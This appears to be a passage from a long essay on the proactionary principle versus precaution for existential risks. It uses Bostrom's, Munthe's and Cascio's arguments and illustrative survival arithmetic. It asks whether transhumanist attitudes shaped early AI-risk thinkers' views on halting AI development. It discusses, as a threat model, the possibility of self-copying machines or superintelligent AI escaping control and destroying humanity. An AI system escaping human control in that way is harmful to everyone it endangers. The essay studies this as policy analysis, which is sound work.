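Wildavsky and More both argued that people become safer by trying things and correcting their mistakes. Early boilers exploded, for example, and the surviving engineers built better ones. This argument depends on the unstated assumption that someone survives each mistake to learn from it.

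Bostrom had made the point in *Existential Risks* three years before the exchange. People have learned to cope with dangerous animals, car accidents, poisonous foods and epidemics because these have happened many times, and even the worst of them left most of humanity alive. Extinction would happen only once, with "no opportunity to learn from errors", so waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage cannot work. People would have to foresee such threats, act decisively beforehand and accept the moral and economic costs. Bostrom called this a "proactive approach", a term close to More's "proactionary", although the attitudes they describe are rather different.

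He gave further reasons why ordinary methods would fail. Laws and institutions that grew out of experience with smaller disasters may not suit the risk of extinction, and people may not fear extinction enough, since they have never seen it happen. Reducing the risk also benefits everybody, whether or not they paid for it, so markets will probably do too little of it. This is awkward for More, who hoped that liability, industry standards and ethical investors would take over much of the role of regulation.

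More's best answer is that people can learn from warnings that fall short of catastrophe. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a species-destroying meteor partly because smaller ones hit the Earth. Bostrom also described Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. They accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. Biologists learned from this, without any human deaths, that a small change can make a virus far deadlier.

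Burton's *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk* gives some support to this answer, though it is not about More. Burton complains that Bostrom's approach encourages people to see an extinction as a single event that either happens or doesn't, when it would usually be the end of a long process in which people could intervene. But he also sees how hard it would be to prepare. People solve particular problems by trial and error, and they form habits that help with whole classes of similar problems, so they need to make fewer mistakes. Because those habits come from earlier mistakes too, people would somehow have to acquire them without making the mistakes in order to avoid extinction.

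Trial and error can help prevent extinction if it gives warnings early enough and people stop when they see them. An engineered virus might give such warnings in a laboratory. A self-copying machine that fails a hundred times and then works might give none, because every failure would look harmless. Even when there is a warning, More's burden of proof makes it harder to act on, because the people who want to stop must show that they have interpreted it correctly.

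### How the clauses treat an unprecedented danger

Suppose a laboratory wants to build a machine that copies itself. A few of its engineers think the machine might escape and destroy all life over the next twenty years, but they can't say how likely this is. Nothing like this has ever happened. The table shows how More's November 2005 draft applies to their concern.

| Part of the draft | What it does for the engineers' case |
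|---|---|
| Burden of proof on those who propose restrictions | Weakens it, because they cannot prove something unprecedented |
| Human life before other species, and human health before the environment | Little, because food poisoning also threatens human life |
| Immediate threats before distant ones | Weakens it |
| Known and proven threats before hypothetical ones | Weakens it |
| More certain threats before less certain ones | Weakens it |
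| Irreversible impacts before transient ones | Strengthens it |
| Restrictions only where probability and severity are both significant | Defeats it, if "unknown" does not count as "significant" |
| A discount for harms that people could adapt to | Nothing, because nobody can adapt to extinction |

Only one of these clearly favours the engineers, and it is the second half of the last item in More's order of priorities. If More meant the order strictly, irreversibility would do little more than break ties. The order also guides the choice among "measures to ameliorate unwanted side effects". The next clause, on proportionality, covers whether to restrict an activity at all, and it does not mention irreversibility. More could have solved much of the problem by moving a few words.

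The proportionality clause is the principle's biggest problem when one mistake could be final. When More warned against spending money and time on "merely hypothetical" threats, he was thinking of traces of pesticide on fruit. But every risk that a new technology will cause human extinction is hypothetical in this sense, and will remain so until it is too late to act.

Bostrom avoids the difficulty by defining risk in terms of what people know at the time. He gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared would set fire to the atmosphere. Scientists now know this was physically impossible, but he still counts the test as the first existential risk that humans created, because given what people knew then, there was some chance it would happen. A few weeks of calculation were obviously worth doing, even though the danger was hypothetical. Under More's draft, the worriers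 would have had the burden of proof, and their fear would have ranked below the proven dangers of handling explosives.

Bostrom thought the core wisdom of the precautionary principle was that people have to act on their best current estimate of a risk. But in the same footnote he warned that stronger versions, including those about who bears the burden of proof, could easily become "unreasonably simplistic", so his view isn't an endorsement of the Wingspread statement. More's rule is also about who bears the burden of proof.

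### The arithmetic of survival

Yudkowsky gave no figures in his message, so the ones here are illustrative. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, the chance of surviving two years is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and the chance of surviving a hundred years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The same calculation applies to a hundred separate technologies that each carry a 1% chance of ruin.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
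|---|---|---|
| 1%, never falling | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1%, never falling | 90% | 37% |
| 1%, halving every ten years | 82% | 82% |
| 1%, halving every twenty years | 68% | 67% |
| 1% for twenty years, then none | 82% | 82% |
| 5% for three years, then none | 86% | 86% |

The second row shows what Yudkowsky meant by a death sentence. Making a steady risk ten times smaller lets humanity last about ten times longer, but extinction still comes eventually. If the risk keeps shrinking, there is a good chance that humanity never becomes extinct. Three years at a 5% annual risk are worse over a century than a steady 0.1%, but much better over a millennium.

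This is difficult for More because his rule considers one activity at a time. An official might reasonably decide that a 1% chance is not "significant" and allow the technology. If a hundred officials did the same for a hundred technologies, each would have followed the principle correctly, but humanity would have worse than even odds of surviving. Most versions of the precautionary principle also consider one activity at a time, but officials following the strict ones would have stopped some of the hundred.

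The sum assumes that each gamble is independent, which is sometimes wrong. Whether an atom bomb would ignite the atmosphere depended on a fact of physics. If the first test did not ignite it, the second would not either, so the physicists took that risk only once. For doubts of this kind, More is right that acting teaches people something, since a single success shows everyone who follows that the danger is absent. But risks from accidents or malice remain after a success. A laboratory that has contained a deadly virus for ten years could still let it out in the eleventh.

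The table also leaves open whether people should slow down. Suppose the risk halves every ten years because of safety research, and a ban slows that research so that each halving takes twenty. The chance of lasting a thousand years falls from 82% to 67%. But if a moratorium suspends the danger itself while the safety research continues, the chance rises. People arguing about a particular technology therefore need to ask whether a halt would slow the safety research or suspend the danger.

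### Expected value and invented numbers

More's defenders can say that the principle already covers this, because in his short statement of it he tells people to consider the size of a possible harm as well as its probability. With eight billion people alive, a one in 100,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, more than are caused by most of the proven threats a health ministry deals with.

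The reply is sound but incomplete, because an official could apply this clause in good faith and still risk human extinction. A technology that would save 100 million lives but has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people would pass, since the expected deaths are only 80 million. If a hundred such technologies came along one after another, each would pass, and humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving them all. Counting expected deaths gives the wrong answer only for someone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time, because it also prevents future generations from existing.

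Bostrom did think so, and he noted that counting future generations multiplies the harm. In his draft, More asked decision makers to consider "all potentially affected parties", which could include people not yet born, but he didn't say whether it does.

Counting future people makes it possible to argue for banning anything without evidence. Suppose there could be a hundred trillion of them, and a campaigner claims that a new kitchen cleaner has a one in a billion chance of ending humanity. The expected loss is 100,000 lives, which would justify a ban, and nobody can show that the chance is smaller. Bostrom (2013) wrote in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that many theories of value give enormous expected value to even relatively small reductions in existential risk, and the kitchen cleaner example shows how this reasoning can be misused.

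More's preference for proven threats is therefore more sensible than it first seemed, because it keeps the kitchen cleaner on the shelves. But it treats the engineers with the self-copying machine the same way as the campaigner, although they can point to a mechanism and the campaigner can't. Under a better rule, we would judge an estimate by how good the reasons behind it are, rather than by whether the harm has already happened.

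### Munthe's black hole

The Gothenburg philosopher Christian Munthe thinks advocates of precaution have the opposite problem from More's. They can explain why people should worry about extinction, but not when they may stop. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) starts from the fact that nobody decides with complete knowledge. Officials can act on what they know or delay to learn more, but delay has what he calls a price of precaution, which includes the cost of the research, any risks the research creates, and the benefits people lose in the meantime.

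For ordinary products, institutions set a standard. A drug agency, for example, asks for a certain kind of evidence and then decides. Nobody has to prove that the standard is exactly right, because at some point making a decision matters more than learning more. But if the possible harm is the end of everything, it is hard to see what could matter more than being sure. Every such risk can then take up all the time and money there is.

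Munthe compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should worship God because even a small chance of eternal torment outweighs any inconvenience. He says that those who want urgent action on existential risk should explain either where they would stop or why they don't attend mass. Olle Häggström, who wrote a book on such risks, replied that religions contradict one another about how to escape damnation, so the wager recommends nothing in particular. He added that religious claims have much less behind them than the scenarios that worry researchers, and that he wanted only a moderate amount of investigation.

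Munthe was not persuaded. He said that there are also many imaginable ways for humanity to end, and that any cut-off for far-fetched ones is arbitrary. He asked what justified moderation, given the size of the stakes.

The first of these answers seems weak. Worshipping one god may offend another, but tracking asteroids does not make a pandemic more likely. The two compete only for money, which people can divide between them. His argument about the cut-off is stronger. Nearly everyone would ignore the kitchen cleaner and worry about a modified smallpox virus, but it is hard to state a rule that separates them and explains all the cases in between.

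He offers two ways to handle this problem. The first is to choose an option that is "good enough". Say a company has ten choices, from using a new crop immediately to never using it, with increasing amounts of research in between. If the sixth gives a decent understanding of the ecological danger at a bearable cost, choosing less research is irresponsible, and demanding more is hard to justify. How much research is reasonable also depends on the alternatives. Patients with no treatment should not have to wait long for a new one, while patients who already have a decent treatment can wait longer.

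Munthe admits that he hasn't worked out what counts as good enough, but his example comes close to what divided the extropians from their critics. In it, if everyone lived to 300 and a new technology might extend this to 400 or 500 with some unclear risks, hardly any extra risk would be worth taking. If people lived only to 30, 40 or 50 depending on the option chosen, none of the options would be good enough. Max More regarded a world in which everyone ages and dies as a continuing disaster, so he was bound to accept more risk than someone who thinks eighty years is a reasonable life.

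The second way out, which Munthe slightly prefers, is practical. People are reluctant to start large, vague projects, and once they have started, they find reasons never to finish. He therefore suggests setting an investigation's limits in advance, including points at which it will end or people may leave it. The limits can be somewhat arbitrary, as long as they work reasonably well. Max More could accept much of this, because his draft already required a trigger for revisiting decisions.

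The laboratory with the self-copying machine might agree to spend three years and $50 million studying the engineers' worry and then decide. This caps the time and money spent on the worry. But if the question is still open after three years, the laboratory has to choose under the same uncertainty as before, and a deadline is a bad reason to risk everybody's life. Munthe's limits are more useful for deciding when to stop studying a danger than for deciding whether to go ahead.

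### When the ban is the irreversible step

A ban might also be the mistake that nobody can undo. Bostrom's existential risks include some disasters that people would survive, such as a "crunch", in which human life continues but can never develop into the much more capable "posthuman" form that transhumanists hope for. If Joy had persuaded the whole world to give up his three technologies for good, the result might have been a crunch. Not everyone accepts this definition of existential risk. *Democratising Risk*, a critical account of the field, lists among the field's assumptions the belief that failing to realise a hugely valuable technological future would itself be an existential catastrophe.

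The argument applies much better to relinquishment than to a moratorium. Bostrom classed even a worldwide "dark age" as endurable, provided that it ended. People who need the technology during a five-year halt will die, and More was right to count them, but humanity can resume development in the sixth year.

His defenders could answer that temporary measures tend to become permanent. In a lecture in July 2005, More warned that a global regulator might impose the most restrictive policies on everyone. When one country bans a crop, its citizens can see what they are missing by looking at countries that allow it, but a worldwide ban removes that comparison. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of work by Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues more broadly that values, institutions and distributions of power could become locked in over the coming century, so survival is not the only thing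 with permanent consequences. An agency strong enough to stop a technology everywhere might be one of the institutions that become locked in.

The worry that a ban could be permanent is serious, but it conflicts with another belief held by opponents of relinquishment. More, Kurzweil and Reynolds had all argued that no worldwide ban could hold. If they were right, a ban would be useless or even harmful, but it would hardly be permanent. To keep the worry, they would have to argue that a ban could fail to stop terrorists while still holding back honest researchers for generations, which is possible but a narrower claim.

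More also believed that people need new technology to stay alive. In the same 2005 lecture he said that people who are comfortable now shouldn't be assumed to stay that way, since nature and other human beings constantly produce new threats. The natural threats matter little here. Bostrom thought that apart from extremely rare impacts from space, there had probably been no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century. If, for illustration, nature had a one in a million chance of wiping out humanity each year, going twenty years without a technology that would protect everyone would add a risk of one in 50,000. If the technology itself carried a 1% risk, and the delay reduced that by only a tenth, waiting would remove fifty times as much risk as it added.

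The human threats are a stronger argument. Nuclear arsenals already exist, and Bostrom thought them a real danger. A technology that made nuclear war much less likely could be worth some risk, as Yudkowsky conceded in 2001. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* similarly argues that people who care most about the distant future should treat the absence of AI as a risk too.

### Cascio's reversibility principle

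If both a technology and a ban can be hard to undo, a natural response is to prefer whichever is easier to undo. Jamais Cascio, a futurist and co-founder of the environmental website WorldChanging, proposed this on the site in March 2006, four months after the exchange on the extropians' list. He wrote that when a technology's harms are uncertain but potentially significant, people should decide with a "strong bias towards the ability to step back and reverse the decision" if those harms become more likely. *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006), a blog post from the same week, reproduces his wording.

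Cascio took something from each side. Like More, he wanted people to base their forecasts of harm on science, count the benefits lost by not going ahead, and revisit the decision as information arrived. He also wanted them to consider unintended uses and how a new technology would interact with existing systems. For example, he thought engineers should design genetically modified organisms to be removable from the environment if problems emerged.

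An encyclopedia entry on the *Proactionary principle* explains why a new technology might need to be reversible. To predict safely what a new organism will do after its release, scientists would have to simulate the whole biosphere. They can't, and an untested release could do irreparable harm to other species. More puts the burden of proof on critics, who can't simulate the biosphere either, so the release would go ahead. Cascio's rule avoids this dispute by requiring the developer to show that the organism can be recalled, which is a much more modest claim.

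Unlike More's clauses, the rule puts irreversibility first when the danger is extinction, which cannot be undone. It also treats a moratorium with a review date quite differently from permanent relinquishment. The engineers with the self-copying machine would win unless the laboratory showed that it could switch off every copy.

Cascio himself saw two weaknesses in the rule. Some choices may be impossible to reverse, and people may not be able to predict outcomes well enough to know which ones. He therefore meant the rule as a habit of mind, and accepted that the most reversible option would sometimes be the wrong one. For example, curing a disease is usually worth doing even if nobody could bring the disease back.

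*Cascio's Reversibility Principle* objects on practical grounds that companies may not retreat from something profitable, that demand will create black markets, and that no one has ever abandoned a weapons technology because of the risks. The last claim goes too far, because the United States gave up biological weapons, the precedent Joy relied on. The objection about profit is stronger. Being able to reverse a decision helps little if everyone with the power to do so is making money from it, as the refiners who added lead to petrol were for decades.

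Other writers took up reversibility mainly for geoengineering, meaning large-scale projects to counteract climate change. In *Vital for futurists*, Wood (2010) reviewed a collection of Cascio's essays on geoengineering and preferred his idea of reversibility to both the precautionary and proactionary principles. Cascio thought nobody knew enough to try any of the schemes yet, and that the most urgent research was to identify those that looked attractive but would be devastating.

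One scheme is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The planes can stop and the particles will fall out of the air, but if countries had gone on burning coal in the meantime, the warming that the particles had been hiding would then arrive quickly. Cascio's wording covers whether people can stop an action, but not whether they can undo the situation it has left them in.

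Chavez (2016), in *Using Legal Principles to Guide Geoengineering Deployment*, includes reversibility and containment of effects among several legal principles for choosing between geoengineering schemes. Containment may be more useful where a mistake could be final. If a trial can harm only one valley, people in the next valley can learn from it, and trial and error works as More said it would. But nobody can confine sulphates in the upper atmosphere to one valley, or be sure of confining a machine that copies itself.

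## Did this stance shape how early AI risk thinkers judged a halt?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who did much to make the danger of superintelligence a subject of study, belonged to the same small transhumanist community as More. In the early 2000s, neither was calling for a halt to AI development. Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early, and Yudkowsky worked at an institute whose founders meant to build it. One obvious explanation is More's stance, since people who have learned to count a ban as a harm will be slow to recommend one.

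The explanation may be right, but people in the same circle share opinions for many reasons, so it needs checking. Dates show who could have read whom, and Yudkowsky later described what he had believed as a young man and where he got those beliefs. Bostrom left no such account, but his arguments can be compared with More's. A rival explanation is that both men rejected a halt because they thought nobody could enforce one.

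### Who wrote first

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted "The Plan to Singularity" to the extropians' list and two others, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The extropians used "Singularity" to mean the upheaval they expected once machines became more intelligent than people. In July, a few months after Joy's essay appeared, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The founders assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral.

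Bostrom announced *Existential Risks* on the extropians' list on 12 May 2001. He had presented it at a Foresight Institute gathering in April and was about to present it again at a transhumanist conference in Berlin. In the paper he thanked Bill Joy for discussions and Robert Freitas, later a keynote participant at the 2004 summit, for comments, so he was talking to both sides. A journal published the paper in 2002, and his essay on what is lost by delaying technology followed in 2003.

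More released the first version of his principle in 2004, too late to have caused any of this. At most, he codified an outlook the group already shared. The outlook was certainly older than the text, because More had opposed central control of technology in 1998 and had answered Joy in 2000 with much the same reasoning. Yudkowsky could have absorbed it, since Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes him and More as very active and influential members of the list in the late 1990s and early 2000s. But the members argued with each other constantly, so reading More's messages does not prove that he agreed with them.

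Early AI risk thinkers could also have influenced More's principle, but there is little sign that they did. Bostrom's argument that trial and error is useless against extinction reached More's mailing list three years before More wrote the principle, yet he gave extinction no separate clause.

### What Yudkowsky says he learned as a child

The best testimony is Yudkowsky's *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), one of a series of posts about how his thinking had changed. His father used to say that if the present system had existed a century earlier, officials would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry. At nine, Yudkowsky read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered people who predicted famine and the exhaustion of the Earth's resources. Yudkowsky also took the book as a reply to everyone who was frightened of nuclear power and wanted to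 regulate it out of existence.

Yudkowsky grew up thinking of the conflict over technology as a long war between good guys and bad guys. The good guys were the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and, in his view, made democracy and the end of slavery economically possible. The bad guys were the sort of people who had once opposed smallpox vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and steam engines. He especially despised a third group, who said that technology has risks as well as benefits and then set up committees to show how cautious they were. He assumed that these people either wanted applause or were secretly trying to regulate the technology out of existence.

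These beliefs are very close to More's. Several of the inventions are the kind More used to ridicule precaution, and the complaint about invisible deaths is Kazman's. Yudkowsky still accepted that complaint in 2008. He cited an estimate that the FDA's slow approvals prevented 5,000 casualties a year and caused at least 20,000 to 120,000, which would mean caution did between 4 and 24 times as much harm as good. A reader signing as wumpus objected that the estimate left out the people the FDA protects simply by existing, because sellers of useless remedies don't bother to apply. That is a fair objection to the numbers, but someone could accept it and still favor faster approvals, since speeding them up doesn't require abolishing the agency.

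Yudkowsky does not mention More or the extropians in the essay. He names his father, Pournelle and science fiction as influences, and he must have encountered the first two before he read the list. He is also careful not to blame them. Pournelle had warned repeatedly that in space a person who seals a pressure suit carelessly once will die. The young Yudkowsky disregarded the warning because in novels such deaths happened to minor characters.

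### How he came to doubt it

Yudkowsky dates his first doubt to an argument about nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998. Some of his fellow technophiles said that defence would be easy and that people could shelter behind walls of diamond-like material. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, that attack had beaten defence since 1945, and that nobody could even secure computer networks, where engineers can observe and control every digit. By the end of the argument he had noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. Until then he had acted as if lives could be lost, "but not the Future."

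By his own account, Yudkowsky had rejected a version of Kurzweil's argument about defences roughly six years before Kurzweil presented it to the Vital Progress Summit. So the technophiles disagreed on the point that matters most for a halt. Yudkowsky first became worried by listening to technophiles he thought were talking nonsense, though he does not say whether this happened on the extropians' list.

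He decided that people had to go "full steam ahead on AI" rather than stop, so that AI would arrive before nanotechnology. He had already been planning to build AI as fast as possible, and now he had another reason to do it. He later thought that he should have halted and reconsidered every conclusion he had reached under the old attitude, and that his mind had instead found reasons to keep them.

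Yudkowsky's account is the strongest evidence that a pro-technology outlook affected what an AI risk thinker wanted done. He describes holding on to a plan after its original justification was gone. He found it hard to drop because any retreat from charging ahead felt to him like joining the people who smiled at both sides and called for proper regulation. He despised those people, and he later regarded his effort to avoid their company as a basic mistake, because doing the opposite of what bad people do does not make anyone right.

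Yudkowsky wrote this account about ten years after the events and is unsure even of the year, but MIRI's own history supports the main point, since the institute began with the aim of speeding up AI. The essay explains why he was slow to doubt the plan, but the plan could still have been defensible even if he reached it by poor reasoning. In 2002 Bostrom gave a careful argument for getting AI before nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky repeated that preference after he had come to regard AI as extremely dangerous.

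The larger change came later, between 2000 and 2003 by MIRI's account, when Yudkowsky realised that people would have to solve the problem of giving a smarter-than-human AI the right values. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a later post in the same series, he describes looking back in late 2002 at the AI proposals he had made in 1997. Yudkowsky had persuaded another would-be AI builder of the danger, and the man had cried out that he himself had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought such self-reproach was a trap and says he avoided it.

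Even then Yudkowsky did not call for a halt. The institute still hoped to build AI, and turned to the problem of making it friendly. In *relitigating the race to build friendly ai*, a 2025 discussion, a critic who had opposed this plan at the time describes it as Yudkowsky's second idea, the first being to go as fast as possible. The critic thinks a small team working quickly and in secret could not have checked its own work well enough, and that the institute might have destroyed the world if its ideas had come closer to succeeding. Another participant replies that someone was going to build such a machine sooner or later, and that a government project would probably have done no better. This defence holds only if people could not have prevented everyone from building it.

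Brian Jaress, a reader of the 2008 essay, described a different upbringing. He had heard about many particular cases, some good and some bad, before he ever thought of technology as a single thing to be for or against. He wondered whether two people who agree that technology is good overall, with exceptions, might apply the idea differently if one learned it as a child and the other worked it out as an adult. That seems a sensible worry about Yudkowsky, and also about a principle that gives vaccines and self-copying machines the same starting presumption.

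### Bostrom's ten million years

The evidence about Bostrom comes from his arguments, since he did not write an essay about his childhood beliefs. Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* with a loss that even More had not counted. He argues that the energy of stars burning now is going unused, and that an advanced civilisation could use it to support enormous numbers of people. Every year of delay in developing the technology therefore loses lives that could have been worth living.

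One of his two estimates of the loss starts with the roughly 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. If each star could support ten billion people, 10^23 people could be alive at any one time. If each person lived for a century, a hundred-year delay would lose 10^23 lives, or more than ten trillion per second.

The other estimate assumes that minds can run on computers. If the machinery around each star performs 10^42 operations a second, and a human mind needs 10^17, then each star could run 10^25 minds. All the stars together could run 10^38, and one second of delay would lose about 10^29 lives. Bostrom said the exact figures did not matter as long as they were huge.

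So far this is More's complaint about moratoriums on a much larger scale, and it seems to follow that bringing technology forward by even one second would do more good than almost any charity. But Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the years or decades by which people might now delay expansion into space are trivial compared with losing that whole future to extinction. He judged that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

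The arithmetic is simple. If the usable future lasts a billion years, one per cent of it is ten million years. To be more exact, let T be the length of that future and p the chance of reaching it, and suppose every year is worth the same. Without a delay, the expected number of good years is p × T. A delay of d years that raises the chance by one percentage point changes this to (p + 0.01) × (T − d). The two are equal when

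d = 0.01 × T / (p + 0.01).

If T is a billion years and p is 99%, the break-even delay is ten million years. The break-even delay gets longer as p falls. Bostrom had written in *Existential Risks* that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. With p at 75%, the formula gives about 13 million years.

On the same assumptions, a ten-year moratorium would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival by one in a hundred million. Officials who applied the formula would hardly ever find a moratorium too long, which is far from More's position. The formula is also as open to abuse as the argument about the kitchen cleaner.

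The formula also counts against a moratorium that backfires. If a ten-year halt lowered the chance of survival by one in a hundred million, that would do as much harm as the ten-year delay. A halt that made extinction one percentage point more likely would be a disaster, whatever its benefits. Bostrom's calculation therefore cannot settle whether a halt is a good idea, but it replaces More's question of how much people lose by waiting with the question of whether waiting makes them safer.

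Bostrom, like More, treated delay as a real loss, and he put the phrase "opportunity cost" in his essay's subtitle a year before More's principle. But he reached the opposite verdict on delay because he also counted the loss from extinction, which is much larger. Counting forgone benefits fits the extropians' outlook, but nothing in the essay proves that he got the approach from them. The essay cites Kurzweil and Freitas but not More, and its starting estimate of lost lives comes from the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The approach is also ordinary economics, as Caplan's praise of More had shown.

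### If only living people count

Bostrom's conclusion depends on counting people who do not exist yet. In the last part of the essay, he considered the view that people's obligations are mainly to those who are alive or who will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, but it is no worse for preventing the births of future generations.

He took the population as six billion and supposed that each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That would be a terrible disaster, but of roughly the same order as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would therefore be very important, but it would not override everything else.

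He then added that some people now alive might survive long enough to enjoy the vastly better future. He thought nobody should put the chance below 1%, because forecasts of technology have such a poor record. Someone who cares about people now alive would want the necessary technology developed before those people die of old age. Such a person would have to weigh their chance of dying naturally against their chance of dying in a catastrophe, and would give more weight to speed.

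As a rough illustration, suppose a technology would end all deaths the moment it arrived. Yudkowsky had put these at 55 million a year. One per cent of six billion people is 60 million, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to about thirteen months if only existing people count. If future people count fully, it would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

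More's reply to Joy makes the most sense on this narrower view, since "serial extinction" and sudden extinction both end in death for the people now living. More did not present his reply as a theory about which people count, and he also argued from the freedom to seek knowledge, so it would be wrong to say that he and Bostrom differed only over future generations. But More's impatience with moratoriums is much easier to defend on this view than on the one Bostrom thought utilitarians should take.

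Bostrom himself saw some appeal in the narrower view. In *Existential Risks* he suggested that, for many people, a desirable future would include as many as possible of the people then alive. If so, even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation eighty years later would be a major existential risk, because nearly everyone alive when he wrote would have missed it. He called this a deep problem about values and left it open.

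He had also built a preference for progress into his definitions. Since a "crunch" counts as an existential disaster, he wrote, people without technology have no chance of avoiding one. He imagined a religious or ecological movement that took over the world and used surveillance to stop progress permanently. But he thought disasters of this type were much less likely than sudden extinction, and he advised against letting them dominate people's thinking.

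### Could anyone have enforced a halt?

In 2002, Bostrom gave practical reasons against bans. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential in a world of many independent states and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban might be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a few violations would do limited damage, but not for machines that copy themselves in the wild, since a single violation could be fatal to humanity. Reynolds used the same reasoning against a ban on nanotechnology a year later.

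Bostrom instead proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive, which he called differential technological development. People should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, such as vaccines and sensors for detecting pathogens. He put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could advise on policy and would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and a working defence. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He admitted that superintelligence had its own dangers, but said people would have to face them at some point anyway.

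This last step is the weakest, because even if people must face a danger eventually, they may do better after twenty years of preparation than after five. Bostrom did not ask in that passage how much a delay might help, although by his own calculations the following year, that was the only question worth asking. He may have thought that nanotechnology would arrive during the delay, which would be a good reason for haste if true.

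Bostrom did not object to restriction as such, and even accepted the use of force. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built a machine able to assemble almost anything atom by atom. Designs for destructive self-copying machines were already on the internet, a defence would take much longer, and other laboratories were close behind. He thought responsible countries should agree to limit the use of these assemblers, with thorough monitoring, until the defences were ready. They should put pressure on any country that refused and, if that failed, threaten or attack it. The intervention should be no greater than necessary, and it might be right to compensate the country's people afterwards, since few of them would be to blame.

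Bostrom regarded a country that went ahead without adequate regulation as committing an act of aggression, even if it had attacked nobody. It is hard to imagine More agreeing, given his 2005 warning about what a global regulator might do. The assembler plan also qualifies Bostrom's remark that bans are impossible. He evidently believed that a few powerful states could hold back a technology for a limited time if they were frightened enough, and that waiting for a demonstration of the danger would be fatal.

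Yudkowsky developed the practical argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter drafted by August 2006 for a book edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. He sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs only one capable group with enough money. A majoritarian strategy needs most people to cooperate, and works only if the rest cannot cause a global catastrophe. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person does not cooperate.

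Yudkowsky classified speeding up a good technology as a local strategy and slowing down a bad one as a majoritarian strategy, which is difficult. Halting or giving up a technology, he wrote, "tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy". He thought raising a hundred million dollars was hard, but far easier than changing the politics of the whole world. If one group could build an AI that destroys everyone, an agreement among the others would only postpone the disaster. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs must eventually turn up.

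He did not claim that halting would be undesirable if people could do it. Elsewhere in the chapter he wrote that the only defence against a hostile superintelligence was not to build it, and called this excellent advice. He also described what a friendly AI might achieve, including an end to disease, but did not use the lives it would save as an argument against a halt.

Unanimity is harder to achieve when more groups can do the dangerous thing. If each group that signs a treaty independently has a 5% chance of secretly breaking it, the chance that all of them comply is about 86% with three groups (0.95^3), 36% with twenty, and less than 1% with a hundred. A halt might therefore be realistic while a technology needs rare materials or huge factories, but hopeless once it does not. Bostrom had made this exception in 2002, but in these passages neither he nor Yudkowsky examined whether it might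 apply to advanced AI.

Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to a suggestion that people should hold off on AI until they had made humans more intelligent. He was not against enhancement, but he refused to adopt a plan that would end in catastrophe if AI came first. One reason he thought it might come first was that regulatory agencies might not approve the enhancement experiments, which echoed the old complaint about cautious regulators.

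### Three different claims

People who opposed a halt made at least three separate claims: that it does harm, because people lose the technology's benefits; that it is impossible, because somebody will always carry on; and that it favours the careless, because those who obey it are the people one would most want in the lead. Each claim needs different evidence, and someone can hold one without the others.

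| Who and when | Does a halt do harm? | Is it impossible? | Does it favour the careless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More, 2000 | Yes, people go on dying | Yes, everyone would have to agree | Yes, the knowledge would pass to the hateful |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Not given as a reason | Called Joy's remedies unworkable | Not given as a reason |
| Bostrom, 2002, in *Existential Risks* | Yes, if it is permanent or very long | Probably, for profitable technologies | Yes, some countries would forge ahead |
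| Bostrom, 2003 | Yes, but safety matters far more | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Kurzweil, 2004 | Yes, too much suffering remains | Yes, without a totalitarian government | Yes, the least responsible would do the work |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | For drugs; not used as a case against halting AI | Yes, it needs everybody | Partly, others might build AI to a lower standard |

Max More used all three arguments in his answer to Joy, so it is hard to treat enforcement as a completely separate explanation. The extropians had been discussing whether bans could work since at least 2000, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom could have picked up the enforcement argument from them as easily as the one about lost benefits. But anyone who had watched nuclear weapons spread could also have thought of it, including people with no fondness for technology.

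If the claim about the careless is right, Bostrom's arithmetic counts against a halt that only careful developers join. Suppose a careful developer would cause a disaster 10% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time, and whoever finishes first settles the matter. If the careful developer has a 70% chance of winning, the total risk is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%, or 22%. If only the careful developer stops, the risk rises to 50%, so the halt would do great harm even if it lasted a week and had no other drawbacks. But if both stop for a few years and safety research halves each of their risks, the total falls to 11%. By Bostrom's formula, with a billion years ahead, that reduction would be worth more than a hundred million years of delay.

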